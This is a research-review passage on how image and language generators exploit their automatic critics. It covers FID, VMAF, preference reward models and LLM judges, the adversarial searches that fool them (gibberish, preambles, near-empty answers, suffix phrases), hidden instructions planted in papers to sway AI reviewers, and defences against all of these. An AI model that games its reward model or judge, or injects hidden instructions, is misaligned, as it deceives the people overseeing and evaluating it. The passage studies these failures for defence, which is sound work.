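A generator can also get a misleadingly low FID when nobody is trying to manipulate the score. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet. It reached an FID on portraits comparable to StyleGAN2's, but other researchers concluded from a human preference study that its faces tended to be worse and less varied. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of the two generators with about the same FID and similar variation. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and StyleGAN2 also scored clearly better on the distance based on CLIP.

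They believe that the discriminator leaked information about ImageNet classes, so the generator learned to reproduce the details that affect FID. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this. People could see the distorted faces, but not the improvement that offset them in the score.

FID is more dependable for following a single training run or comparing small changes to one system. It can also worsen when individual pictures improve. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes two adjustments that have this effect, making the prompt steer the generator more strongly and adding denoising steps. The paper measured improvement with ImageReward, which is itself a learned critic.

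*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) goes further and uses this kind of distance as a training loss. This improved the visual quality of several generators, so training on a flawed metric doesn't always make pictures worse. However, leading generators already get better FIDs than real validation photographs, even though their pictures are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. Generators trained with features from newer networks produced better-looking pictures but had worse FIDs. *AdvFD* (2026) calls the exploitation of fixed feature networks "Fréchet hacking" and counters it by adding a network that adapts along with the generator.

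### Raising a video score with faint changes

Other metrics score one picture at a time, so researchers can test how they respond to changes in its pixels. VMAF, a trained metric that the video industry uses widely, scores a processed frame by comparing it with the original. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, started from an original frame $R$ and searched for the small change $\delta$ that raised its score most:

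$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{VMAF}(R, R + \delta)$$

The researchers followed VMAF's gradient for 50 to 150 steps and cut back any change above the limit $\varepsilon$. High-quality frames normally score between about 85 and 95. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level added up to 10 points, and a limit of two levels took one frame to 112.5. VMAF normally stops at 100, but the researchers had switched off this cap. With the cap on, a high-quality frame could gain only 5 to 15 points, though standard enhancement methods realistically add just 4 to 6.

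The researchers also limited the average change across the frame, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel. A PSNR of 40 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 brightness steps, and at that level one frame reached a VMAF of 134. Overall, Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the score can grow by about 60% while the frame's subjective quality stays almost the same. They base this on their own example frames, not on ratings from viewers.

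The added patterns tended to make bright pixels brighter and dark ones darker, especially near edges, so the search had produced a faint form of sharpening. Ordinary sharpening and contrast tools also raise VMAF, but by much less for the same amount of change. When the researchers let PSNR fall to about 30, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 brightness steps, artifacts became noticeable but the VMAF score stayed very high.

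Another test used the same kind of gradient search but started from random noise instead of a good frame, adjusting the pixels until VMAF reached 100. The resulting pictures were obviously poor reconstructions of the original, whereas the change to the good frame had been almost invisible.

### Making quality metrics harder to fool

Adversarial training is harder to apply to a quality metric than to a classifier. Adding slight noise to a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but it may slightly lower the quality score the picture deserves, and nobody has rated the altered version. Researchers therefore estimate the missing rating with a metric that compares the altered picture with the original.

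Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, compared this method with two others on a metric that scores pictures without seeing an original. One penalizes large gradients during training. The other inserts a block with an orthogonal layer, which preserves distances. If $H$ is such a layer and $\delta$ is a change to its input $x$, then

$$\|H(x + \delta) - Hx\| = \|\delta\|$$

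so the layer can't amplify the change, whereas an ordinary layer can. The table shows how well each version's ranking of pictures agreed with human ratings (1 is perfect) and how much an attack raised its scores.

| Defence | Agreement with people | Score gain under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.409 |
| Adversarial training | 0.855 | −0.209 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 0.265 |
| Orthogonal block, late in the network | 0.923 | 0.289 |
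| Orthogonal block, at the input | 0.766 | 0.415 |

Adversarial training was the only defence that stopped attacks from raising the score, but it reduced agreement with people more than any other defence except the badly placed block. The gradient penalty and the late orthogonal block preserved nearly all of the agreement, but attacks could still raise the score by about two thirds as much as before. The late block also nearly tripled the time needed to score the test pictures.

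### Training a generator on a preference score

Developers mostly train image generators with reward models that predict which of two pictures people would prefer. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), PickScore learned from about 500,000 comparisons by members of the public, and ImageReward from about 137,000 rankings by expert annotators. HPSv2 is another widely used model of this kind.

A generator can learn from such a model in two ways. Reward backpropagation uses the reward model's gradients. The generator turns noise $x_T$ and a prompt $c$ into a picture $x_0$, and training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to maximize

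$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r\left(x_0(x_T, c; \theta),\, c\right) \right]$$

The gradient passes back through the reward model to show how each pixel should change, then through the generator to show how its weights should change to produce those pixels. Score-only reinforcement learning compares the scores of several pictures for each prompt, as it does with text answers, without using the reward model's gradients.

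Moderate optimization of a preference score gives people pictures they like better. *ImageReward* (2023) compared training a generator by reward backpropagation with picking the highest-scoring of 64 pictures from the unchanged generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. On real users' prompts, human judges preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's 58.4% of the time, and the selected pictures to the original's 73.3% of the time. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.11 to 0.61 with training and to 1.34 with selection, so using gradients doesn't always optimize a score more strongly than selection does.

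Stronger optimization can raise a score while making the pictures worse. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reward backpropagation to raise only the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while scores from two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

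### Sharp and flattened rewards

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat this kind of reward hacking as an adversarial attack that the generator learns to carry out. They expected a reward model to be least trustworthy where its score changes steeply, and measured this as sharpness:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \right]$$

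For each picture $x$, this is the largest drop in score that a change smaller than $\rho$ can cause. They took a single step of length $\rho$ against the gradient instead of searching for the worst change.

Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 by reward backpropagation and tracked the sharpness of the HPSv2 reward during training. They used PickScore and ImageReward as substitutes for human preference, because people could not rate every picture. The pictures tended to score worse on both when the HPSv2 reward was sharper, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

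*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to pictures with bright light, complex compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to pictures with the opposite traits. Training on HPSv2 might therefore lower PickScore just by making pictures brighter, whether or not people like the result. Two quantities that both drift during training can also be strongly correlated without one causing the other.

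Kim and Sim's remedy is to train on the lowest score in a picture's neighbourhood, which they call the flattened reward:

$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \approx r(x) - \rho\, \|\nabla r(x)\|$$

Suppose one picture scores 30 but a tiny change can lower its score to 24, while another scores 28 and no tiny change can lower its score below 27. The ordinary reward ranks the first picture higher, but the flattened reward ranks the second higher. Kim and Sim also look for the worst nearby setting of the generator's weights. Both steps leave the reward model unchanged, unlike the adversarial training that makes classifiers robust.

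They set $\rho$ to 0.01. If this is the length of the change across the whole picture, as their formula defines it, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 512-by-512 picture changes by about 0.003 of a brightness step per value. The method therefore guards against score changes caused by differences in the picture that nobody could see.

The researchers added the flattened reward to four existing training methods. The table shows results for two of them, AlignProp and ReFL, on one set of test prompts.

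| Training on HPSv2 | HPS score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised the HPS score while lowering PickScore, which suggests mild reward hacking. With the flattened reward, all three scores improved. But the score used for training rose more than before, so part of the benefit may come from better optimization rather than less exploitation. ReFL had already raised all three scores without the new method. Kim and Sim ran a human study with 17 annotators but acknowledge it was too small for definite conclusions.

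### Visible artifacts under four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, used score-only reinforcement learning. They trained an image generator called Janus-Pro with four different rewards:

- HPSv2 alone
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture
- ORM, a language model with vision that judges whether the picture matches the prompt
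- HPSv2 and GDino together

Each reward used alone mostly improved scores of its own kind. HPSv2 raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for matching the prompt, and its pictures became oversaturated. GDino and ORM did the reverse and led to simple scenes centred on a few objects. All four set-ups produced pictures with easily visible structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

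To test whether critics penalize such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were for the same prompt, but only one had an artifact. A critic got one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Critic | Clean picture higher | Tie | Artifact higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
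| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Metrics with similar accuracy can have different weaknesses. GDino gave both pictures the same score in most pairs, but when the scores differed, it scored the clean picture higher 78% of the time. HPSv2 always gave the two pictures different scores, but it did little better than chance at scoring the clean one higher. MANIQA, a learned quality metric, scored the picture with the artifact higher in 60% of pairs.

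Hong and colleagues built their own critic, ArtifactReward, by asking a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They automatically refined the question's wording using about 200 example pictures. When the larger Janus-Pro model was trained with HPSv2 alone, GPT-4o rated its realism at 0.47, below the original model's 0.55. Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism rating to 0.66, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

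The rewards may fail to penalize the artifacts rather than encourage them. None of the original four set-ups raised the ArtifactReward score meaningfully during training, which fits the idea that the artifacts persist because nothing removes them. On the smaller Janus-Pro model, GPT-4o rated realism higher after training with each of the four rewards than before. The oversaturated colours are a clearer case of exploitation, because HPSv2 gives vivid pictures higher scores.

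### Combining rewards

Training on HPSv2 and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the pictures still looked saturated and had artifacts. Combining critics can't correct a fault that none of them penalises, and it helps most when their biases are opposite. *Follow-Your-Preference++*, for example, averaged several reward models' choices and got pictures whose brightness and colour fell between what HPSv2 and PickScore reward.

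The problem persists with newer generators and much larger reward models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes from Arena, a site where people compare AI outputs without knowing which model made them. They then trained FLUX.2, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on this model's score alone. The reward kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. With Ideogram 4, another recent generator, they added a reward for rendering requested text correctly. Even the best version trained on these two rewards won only 27% of comparisons with the original, according to an AI judge.

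Ban and colleagues therefore added checklists of what each prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, of what the picture should leave out. When they examined 205 failures of the resulting FLUX.2 model, they found two recurring problems. One was garbled text that nobody had requested, and the other was photographic realism in place of a requested style, such as a storybook illustration. To discourage both, they used an AI judge as a veto:

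$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the picture's preference reward relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 if the judge detects either problem and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1.5 drops to 0 if the picture contains garbled text, and a reward of −0.5 stays the same. A picture never gets extra reward for avoiding the problem, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the judge's check. The trained generator won 63% of comparisons with the original when the judge's verdict was used as a veto, but only 53% when it was used as an ordinary reward.

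In blind votes by Arena's users, the final version of FLUX.2 scored 69 Elo points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The veto contributed less to this gain than the checklists did, since a version without the veto had already gained about 57 points.

Garbled text is obvious in a single picture, but Ban and colleagues found it hard to tell from one whether a generator had drifted too far towards realism. Their judge therefore compared each picture with one that the original generator had made for the same prompt.

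### Whether gradient access explains the difference

FID and VMAF scores improved with little or no visible change, whereas trained generators often failed in ways anyone could see. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that reward backpropagation is more prone to hacking because it uses the reward model's gradients. Gradients help find faint patterns, as the arithmetic of small changes suggests, but they don't explain why only some failures are visible.

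Hong and colleagues and Ban and colleagues both found visible failures when training on scores alone. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator trained with HPSv2's scores but not its gradients collapsed into severe oversaturation at about step 160 while its score kept rising. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO rescales scores within a group. If four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, GRPO gives the gaps between them the same weight as gaps between 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so tiny and possibly meaningless differences can drive large updates.

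Gradient-based training can also avoid visible failure. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, used the same combination of reward models in two ways on a fast generator called SANA-Sprint. In one, reward backpropagation changed the generator itself. In the other, the generator stayed frozen, and a small network $f$ learned to adjust the random noise $x_0$ from which the generator $g$ makes each picture. It minimized

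$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x_0)\|^2 - r\left(g(x_0 + f(x_0))\right)\right]$$

The first term penalizes large adjustments to the noise. It approximates the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and ordinary noise, which is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the resulting pictures and the original generator's pictures. On GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and counts, the original generator scored 0.70 with one generation step and 0.73 with four. Training the generator directly lowered these scores to 0.67 and 0.62, while adjusting the noise raised them to 0.75 and 0.77. Eyring and colleagues' example pictures from the directly trained generator also showed signs of reward hacking.

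What the optimization could change, and by how much, fits the results better than gradient access does.

| Experiment | Critic's gradients used | What could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, FID | Yes | Choice of pictures only | Score improved, no clear visible difference |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues, good frame | Yes | Pixels, within a tight limit | Score improved, little visible change |
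| Kuznetsov and colleagues, noise | Yes | Pixels, without a limit | Poor picture |
| Eyring and colleagues, input noise | Yes | Noise, with a penalty | Better match with prompts |
| Eyring and colleagues, generator | Yes | Generator's weights | Worse match with prompts |
| Hong and colleagues | No | Generator's weights | Visible artifacts |

In the metric experiments, the changes stayed invisible largely because the researchers required them to be. Without that limit, a larger change usually earns a higher score. In Kuznetsov and colleagues' tests, the gain in VMAF grew roughly as the permitted change raised to the power of 2.2, so doubling the change multiplied the gain by about 4.6. Training a generator on such a score therefore rewards larger changes even after people can notice them. *ROCM* (2025) found a similar effect when it gradually weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting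 model. Results improved at first, but then actual preference for the pictures peaked and began to fall.

A generator must also raise its score on many different prompts with one set of weights. Vivid colour is easy to apply to every picture, while the faint pattern that most affects a neural network's output depends on the picture. This may steer generators towards visible style changes, although CycleGAN shows that networks can learn to compute a different faint pattern for each picture.

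Visible failures don't rule out hidden ones. Researchers who see oversaturated pictures can explain the rising score and may not look for another cause. Ba and colleagues report that pictures in the early stages of reward hacking differ only slightly from normal ones, and that training is hard to rescue once the signs are clear. After 200 steps in their experiment, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while the two preference scores had fallen by less than 0.1%.

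Adding slight noise or blur to a trained generator's pictures and scoring them again would help show whether its higher scores came mostly from vivid colours or from a faint pattern. Gains from colour should remain, while much of the gain from a faint pattern should disappear, provided that the same treatment barely affects the original generator's scores.

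## Deliberate searches for weaknesses in reward models and AI judges

Researchers can test a critic by searching for outputs that it overrates. A successful search proves that the critic has a weakness, but ordinary training might never find it, because researchers can search without the KL penalty or produce text that no chatbot would write. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the critic is sound, since another method might have worked.

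In searches against language critics, readers can also judge how noticeable an exploit is, because they can see every word. Some searches have produced obvious nonsense, while others have produced ordinary-looking answers.

### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that a reward model would overrate. Before the reward model scored an answer, a fixed table replaced nearly every token with a different one, so even a sensible answer became nonsense. In one version, the table was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, the replacements came from passing the language model's token numbers unchanged to a reward model that numbered its tokens differently. The researchers trained the language model with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using only the reward model's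 scores and no KL penalty.

The main target had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each of 100 new prompts, the researchers compared eight answers with answers from GPT-5.

| Answers | Mean score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, mismatched numbering | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

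When GPT-5's answer scores 17.48 and the other answer scores 43.78, the usual preference formula gives GPT-5's answer about four chances in a trillion of winning. Random tokens scored low, so the reward model doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Before training, the shuffled answers averaged −18.15 and beat GPT-5's only about 1% of the time, so the attacking model learned particular patterns during training. The method also worked on a second reward model, where the two kinds of gibberish averaged 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5.

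A reader can see at once that these answers are gibberish, a jumble of code fragments and words from several languages, but not why they score so high. Zhang and colleagues cut some of the answers short to see which part mattered. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. The attacking model earned its reward only for complete answers, so it had no reason to make shorter ones score well, but that doesn't explain what the last 256 tokens contribute.

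Ordinary training would probably not lead to long strings of unrelated fragments, even without a KL penalty, because a chatbot hardly ever writes them. The replacement table got around this by turning the attacking model's common words into fragments.

### Fluent answers with an unearned advantage

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an exploit that readers would not notice. They left a chatbot's weights unchanged and trained a second model to write a preamble, a set of instructions placed before the user's question. An AI judge saw only the question and the chatbot's answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 10.

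For each question $q$, the second model wrote two preambles, $p$ and $p'$, which led the chatbot to give the answers $c$ and $c'$. Training reduced

$$\left[R(q,c) - R(q,c') - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} - \ln\frac{\pi(p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p')}\right)\right]^2$$

where $R$ is the judge's score, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are a preamble's probabilities under the trained and the original preamble writer. The part with $\beta$ acts like a KL penalty, but at $\beta = 0.03$ it was very weak. If one answer scores a point higher, the expression reaches zero only when training has multiplied the odds of its preamble over the other by about 300 trillion.

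On MT-Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the preambles raised the judge's average score for Command R7B, a small chatbot, from 7.29 to 7.93. Human experts who didn't know which answers came from which version rated the answers 6.22 without the preambles and 6.24 with them. The judge's scores rose especially on mathematics and reasoning, but the share of correct final answers to those questions fell from 45.9% to 44.2%, averaged over three chatbots. Alazraki and colleagues noticed that the new answers had clearer layouts, with labelled paragraphs, and suggested that this alone may have raised the scores.

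Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks also tried to pick out manipulated answers. They flagged 14% of the answers written with preambles and 12% of untouched ones, compared with 96% of answers with an invented book citation and 97% of those with a score-raising phrase at the end. The 400 answers covered seven conditions, or about 57 each, so this test could have missed a modest difference.

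Software did little better. The researchers used a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and set it to flag at most 5% of unmodified answers. It missed 90% of the answers written with preambles but only 4% of those with the added phrase.

The exploit also worked on judges that were not used in the training. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 7.58 to 8.07, and a Claude Haiku model's from 9.02 to 9.44. Many judges may give higher scores to tidy layouts, in which case a second judge would give little protection.

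Readers can see headings and labelled paragraphs but have no reason to suspect them. The researchers had to compare the judge's scores with human ratings and count correct answers to discover the problem. Some of the preambles were repetitive or meaningless, so an inspector who could read them would have had a clue that was missing from the answers.

This search was closer to ordinary training than the search that produced gibberish, because it used only scores and produced normal answers. But the chatbot's weights never changed, which probably helped keep its answers natural. A policy whose weights change might drift into more conspicuous answers.

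### Near-empty answers marked correct

Other exploits would be obvious to anyone who read the answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first noticed one when an ordinary training run collapsed. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, they tested AI judges with ten answers that had almost no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing a solution. Each judge also received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the submitted one matched it. The table shows how often judges accepted the near-empty answers across five sets of questions.

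| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not always safer. In the Qwen family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters graded well and made fairly few of these errors, while those with 32 and 72 billion made more. Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

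Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped much more in mathematics than in general reasoning. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. A judge that sees a math question might solve it and compare the reference with its own solution instead of the submitted answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that judges often need the question for general reasoning.

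The retrained judge had learned from 160,000 ordinary grading examples plus 20,000 that contained only the opening sentence of a solution, labelled wrong. None of the ten test answers was among them. The judge agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did, so in this case robustness didn't reduce accuracy.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) addresses whether a policy could find such exploits during training. Gradient-based searches tend to produce strings so improbable that a policy would never write them. *AdvJudge-Zero* instead builds short phrases from words that the judge is likely to produce next. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, the phrases it found got more than 90% of wrong answers accepted, compared with 54–72% for the ten hand-picked answers. All six judges were open models. The policy in a real training run may be a different model from the judge, so phrases that are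 likely for one could be rare for the other.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

An AI judge can score each answer by itself or choose between two. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for short phrases that would raise a judge's rating of any text when added to the end. Adding four words raised the average score of summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and the average score of conversational replies from 2.93 to 4.63. When the same model compared two texts, the best phrases raised the altered text's average chance of being chosen only from 50% to between 51% and 57%.

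Raina and colleagues explain that a phrase aimed at an absolute score only has to push the judge towards a high number, while in a comparison it has to work against many different rivals. Their way of comparing texts gives some protection too. They run each comparison in both orders and average the results:

$$p_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(i,j) + 1 - F(j,i)\right]$$

Here $F(i,j)$ is the judge's probability that text $i$ is better than text $j$ when $i$ comes first. If an added phrase only makes the judge favour whichever text comes first, $F(i,j)$ and $F(j,i)$ both rise to 1 and $p_{ij}$ stays at one half.

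Comparing answers doesn't protect a judge from every attack. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) answered every question with the same irrelevant text, designed to disrupt the judge's instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, then a widely used benchmark, this text reached a win rate of 86.5% after adjustment for answer length.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of 15 attacks and 8 defences in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Their strongest attack, which combined several known tricks, succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges scored single translations. When judges compared a poor translation with a good reference, the attack led them to prefer the poor one 51.1% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice.

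Those two rates measure different things. For single answers, the researchers calculated

$$0.1\,(s' - s) - (q' - q)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and $q$ and $q'$ are automatic estimates of the text's real quality, from 0 to 1. Any result above zero counts as a success. If the judge's score stays at 3 while the estimated quality falls from 0.40 to 0.38, the result is 0.02, so the attack succeeds without raising the score at all. GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.8% by this measure, but the average shift was only 0.118, or about 1.2 points out of 10 if the text's quality didn't change.

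The results also varied by task. Across three attacks and four judges, the poor answer won 74.0% of code-summary comparisons but only about 30% in mathematics, logic and factual questions, where the judge has clearer standards to apply.

### What the defences cost

Li, Xu and colleagues measured how well each defence stopped attacks on translation scores and how well it preserved normal grading. They judged the second by whether a filter accepted harmless answers, or whether another type of defence left those answers' scores unchanged. Without any defence, 59.7% of attacks succeeded.

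| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal grading preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity filter on short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second language model that looks for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Extra warnings in the judge's prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |

The defences that blocked most attacks also disrupted much of the normal grading. Rewriting the whole judging prompt worked better than adding warnings. Under one attack, a 7-billion-parameter judge from Mistral chose the worse translation 96% of the time with a popular prompt but 14% of the time with an optimized one. Because the researchers did not design attacks to get past these defences, an attacker who knows which defence is in use could succeed more often.

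Another option is to combine several judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with an attack that adapts to the judge's responses. The attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three different models, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Even a large committee can miss an exploit that relies on a preference all its members share.

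### Searches that collect a judge's mistakes

A search can exploit a judge even if the search was designed to test something else. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined methods for getting chatbots to produce harmful text. One of them, Best-of-N, can generate up to 10,000 responses to a single request, and the attempt counts as a success if a safety judge classifies any response as harmful.

With that many attempts, even a rare mistake becomes likely. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ responses is

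$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

At one error per 1,000 responses, the chance is about 10% for 100 responses and 99.995% for 10,000.

The researchers collected about 6,600 human labels for responses that one safety judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, correcting for the judge's false alarms moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. Four other safety judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. This result doesn't measure their general accuracy, because the selection contained only responses that the first judge had flagged.

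Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy. For some kinds of request, nearly all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Ordinary best-of-N sampling can also select outputs that a critic mistakenly scores highly.

### How judges fare in late 2026

Recent frontier models mostly resist simple attempts to give them orders. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) added a note to the evaluator at the end of the wrong answer in pairs that judges had ranked correctly. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts for Claude Haiku 5.5 and for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With reasoning, the figures were 1.1% for GPT-5.6 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the figure for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, was 77.3%.

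Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, a new type of cheap judge that returns probabilities without writing any text. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct verdicts, including 23.3% for a model called Jev. Leaderboards don't measure robustness, so they can't be used to identify the vulnerable models. By contrast, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that direct orders and excuses worked on Jev at most 1% of the time when it screened requests for harmful content, and at most 6% of the time on ordinary language models, including GPT-6 Astra. A judge that is robust at one task may therefore be vulnerable at another.

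These low rates apply to simple, ready-made attacks. The strongest attack in *Same Attack, Different Judge* targeted the judge's severity score instead of giving the judge instructions. Strong judges also have preferences that a policy could exploit without any suspicious text. GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate, and most of the decision models lost between 15 and 33 points. A human reader might well prefer the more elaborate answer too.

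### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

People have already used hidden text against AI judges outside the laboratory. In 2025 the journal *Nature* reported that some researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts asking AI reviewers for a positive review, using white text on a white background or invisible characters. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) also notes examples on the preprint server arXiv. These cases don't show how often the hidden text changed a decision.

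In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models review 898 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, then repeated the reviews with an instruction hidden in each paper. A person looking at the page would see something ordinary, such as copyright information, but software that extracted the text would get the instruction. With some models, a substantial share of the papers that had scored below 8 out of 10 rose to 8 or more, though the effect varied sharply between model families. The 12 models included several older and smaller ones, so this result is compatible with the low rates for the best judges in late 2026.

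Conferences have responded by banning hidden instructions to language models and by regulating the use of AI in peer review. According to Li, Xiong and colleagues, ICLR's 2026 policy classifies such instructions as research misconduct. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, introduced rules for 2026 that let reviewers use language models that protect authors' privacy. AAAI and Stanford's Agents4Science conference formally adopted AI reviewers, so dishonest authors can be more certain that an AI will read their papers.

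An author who hides an instruction for an AI reviewer already knows what the instruction should do and doesn't need to learn from the reviewer's scores. The trick relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions, and people miss it because they and the model receive different text. A chatbot in training usually produces plain text that raters can read in full, so it can't hide instructions this way. It might be able to if it produced formatted documents or web pages.

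Hidden text is also easier to defend against. Software can compare an image of each page with the text it extracts from the file. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write hidden instructions and another to give the same review with and without them. This training worked better than fixed defences, but it requires a clean copy of each paper to show what the review should have been. When a policy learns a rewarded habit such as tidy layout, developers have no clean copy of its answers, and they may not know which feature to remove to make one.

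## Language models trained against reward models and AI judges

Ordinary training often finds a critic's weaknesses, even though it isn't designed to look for them. Researchers usually detect this by scoring the policy's answers with a stronger evaluator or comparing them with known correct answers. The resulting score, called the gold reward, stands in for true quality. If the critic's score rises much faster than the gold reward, the policy is probably exploiting the critic.

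### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this gap systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

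The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved as $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. These formulas fitted the gold reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

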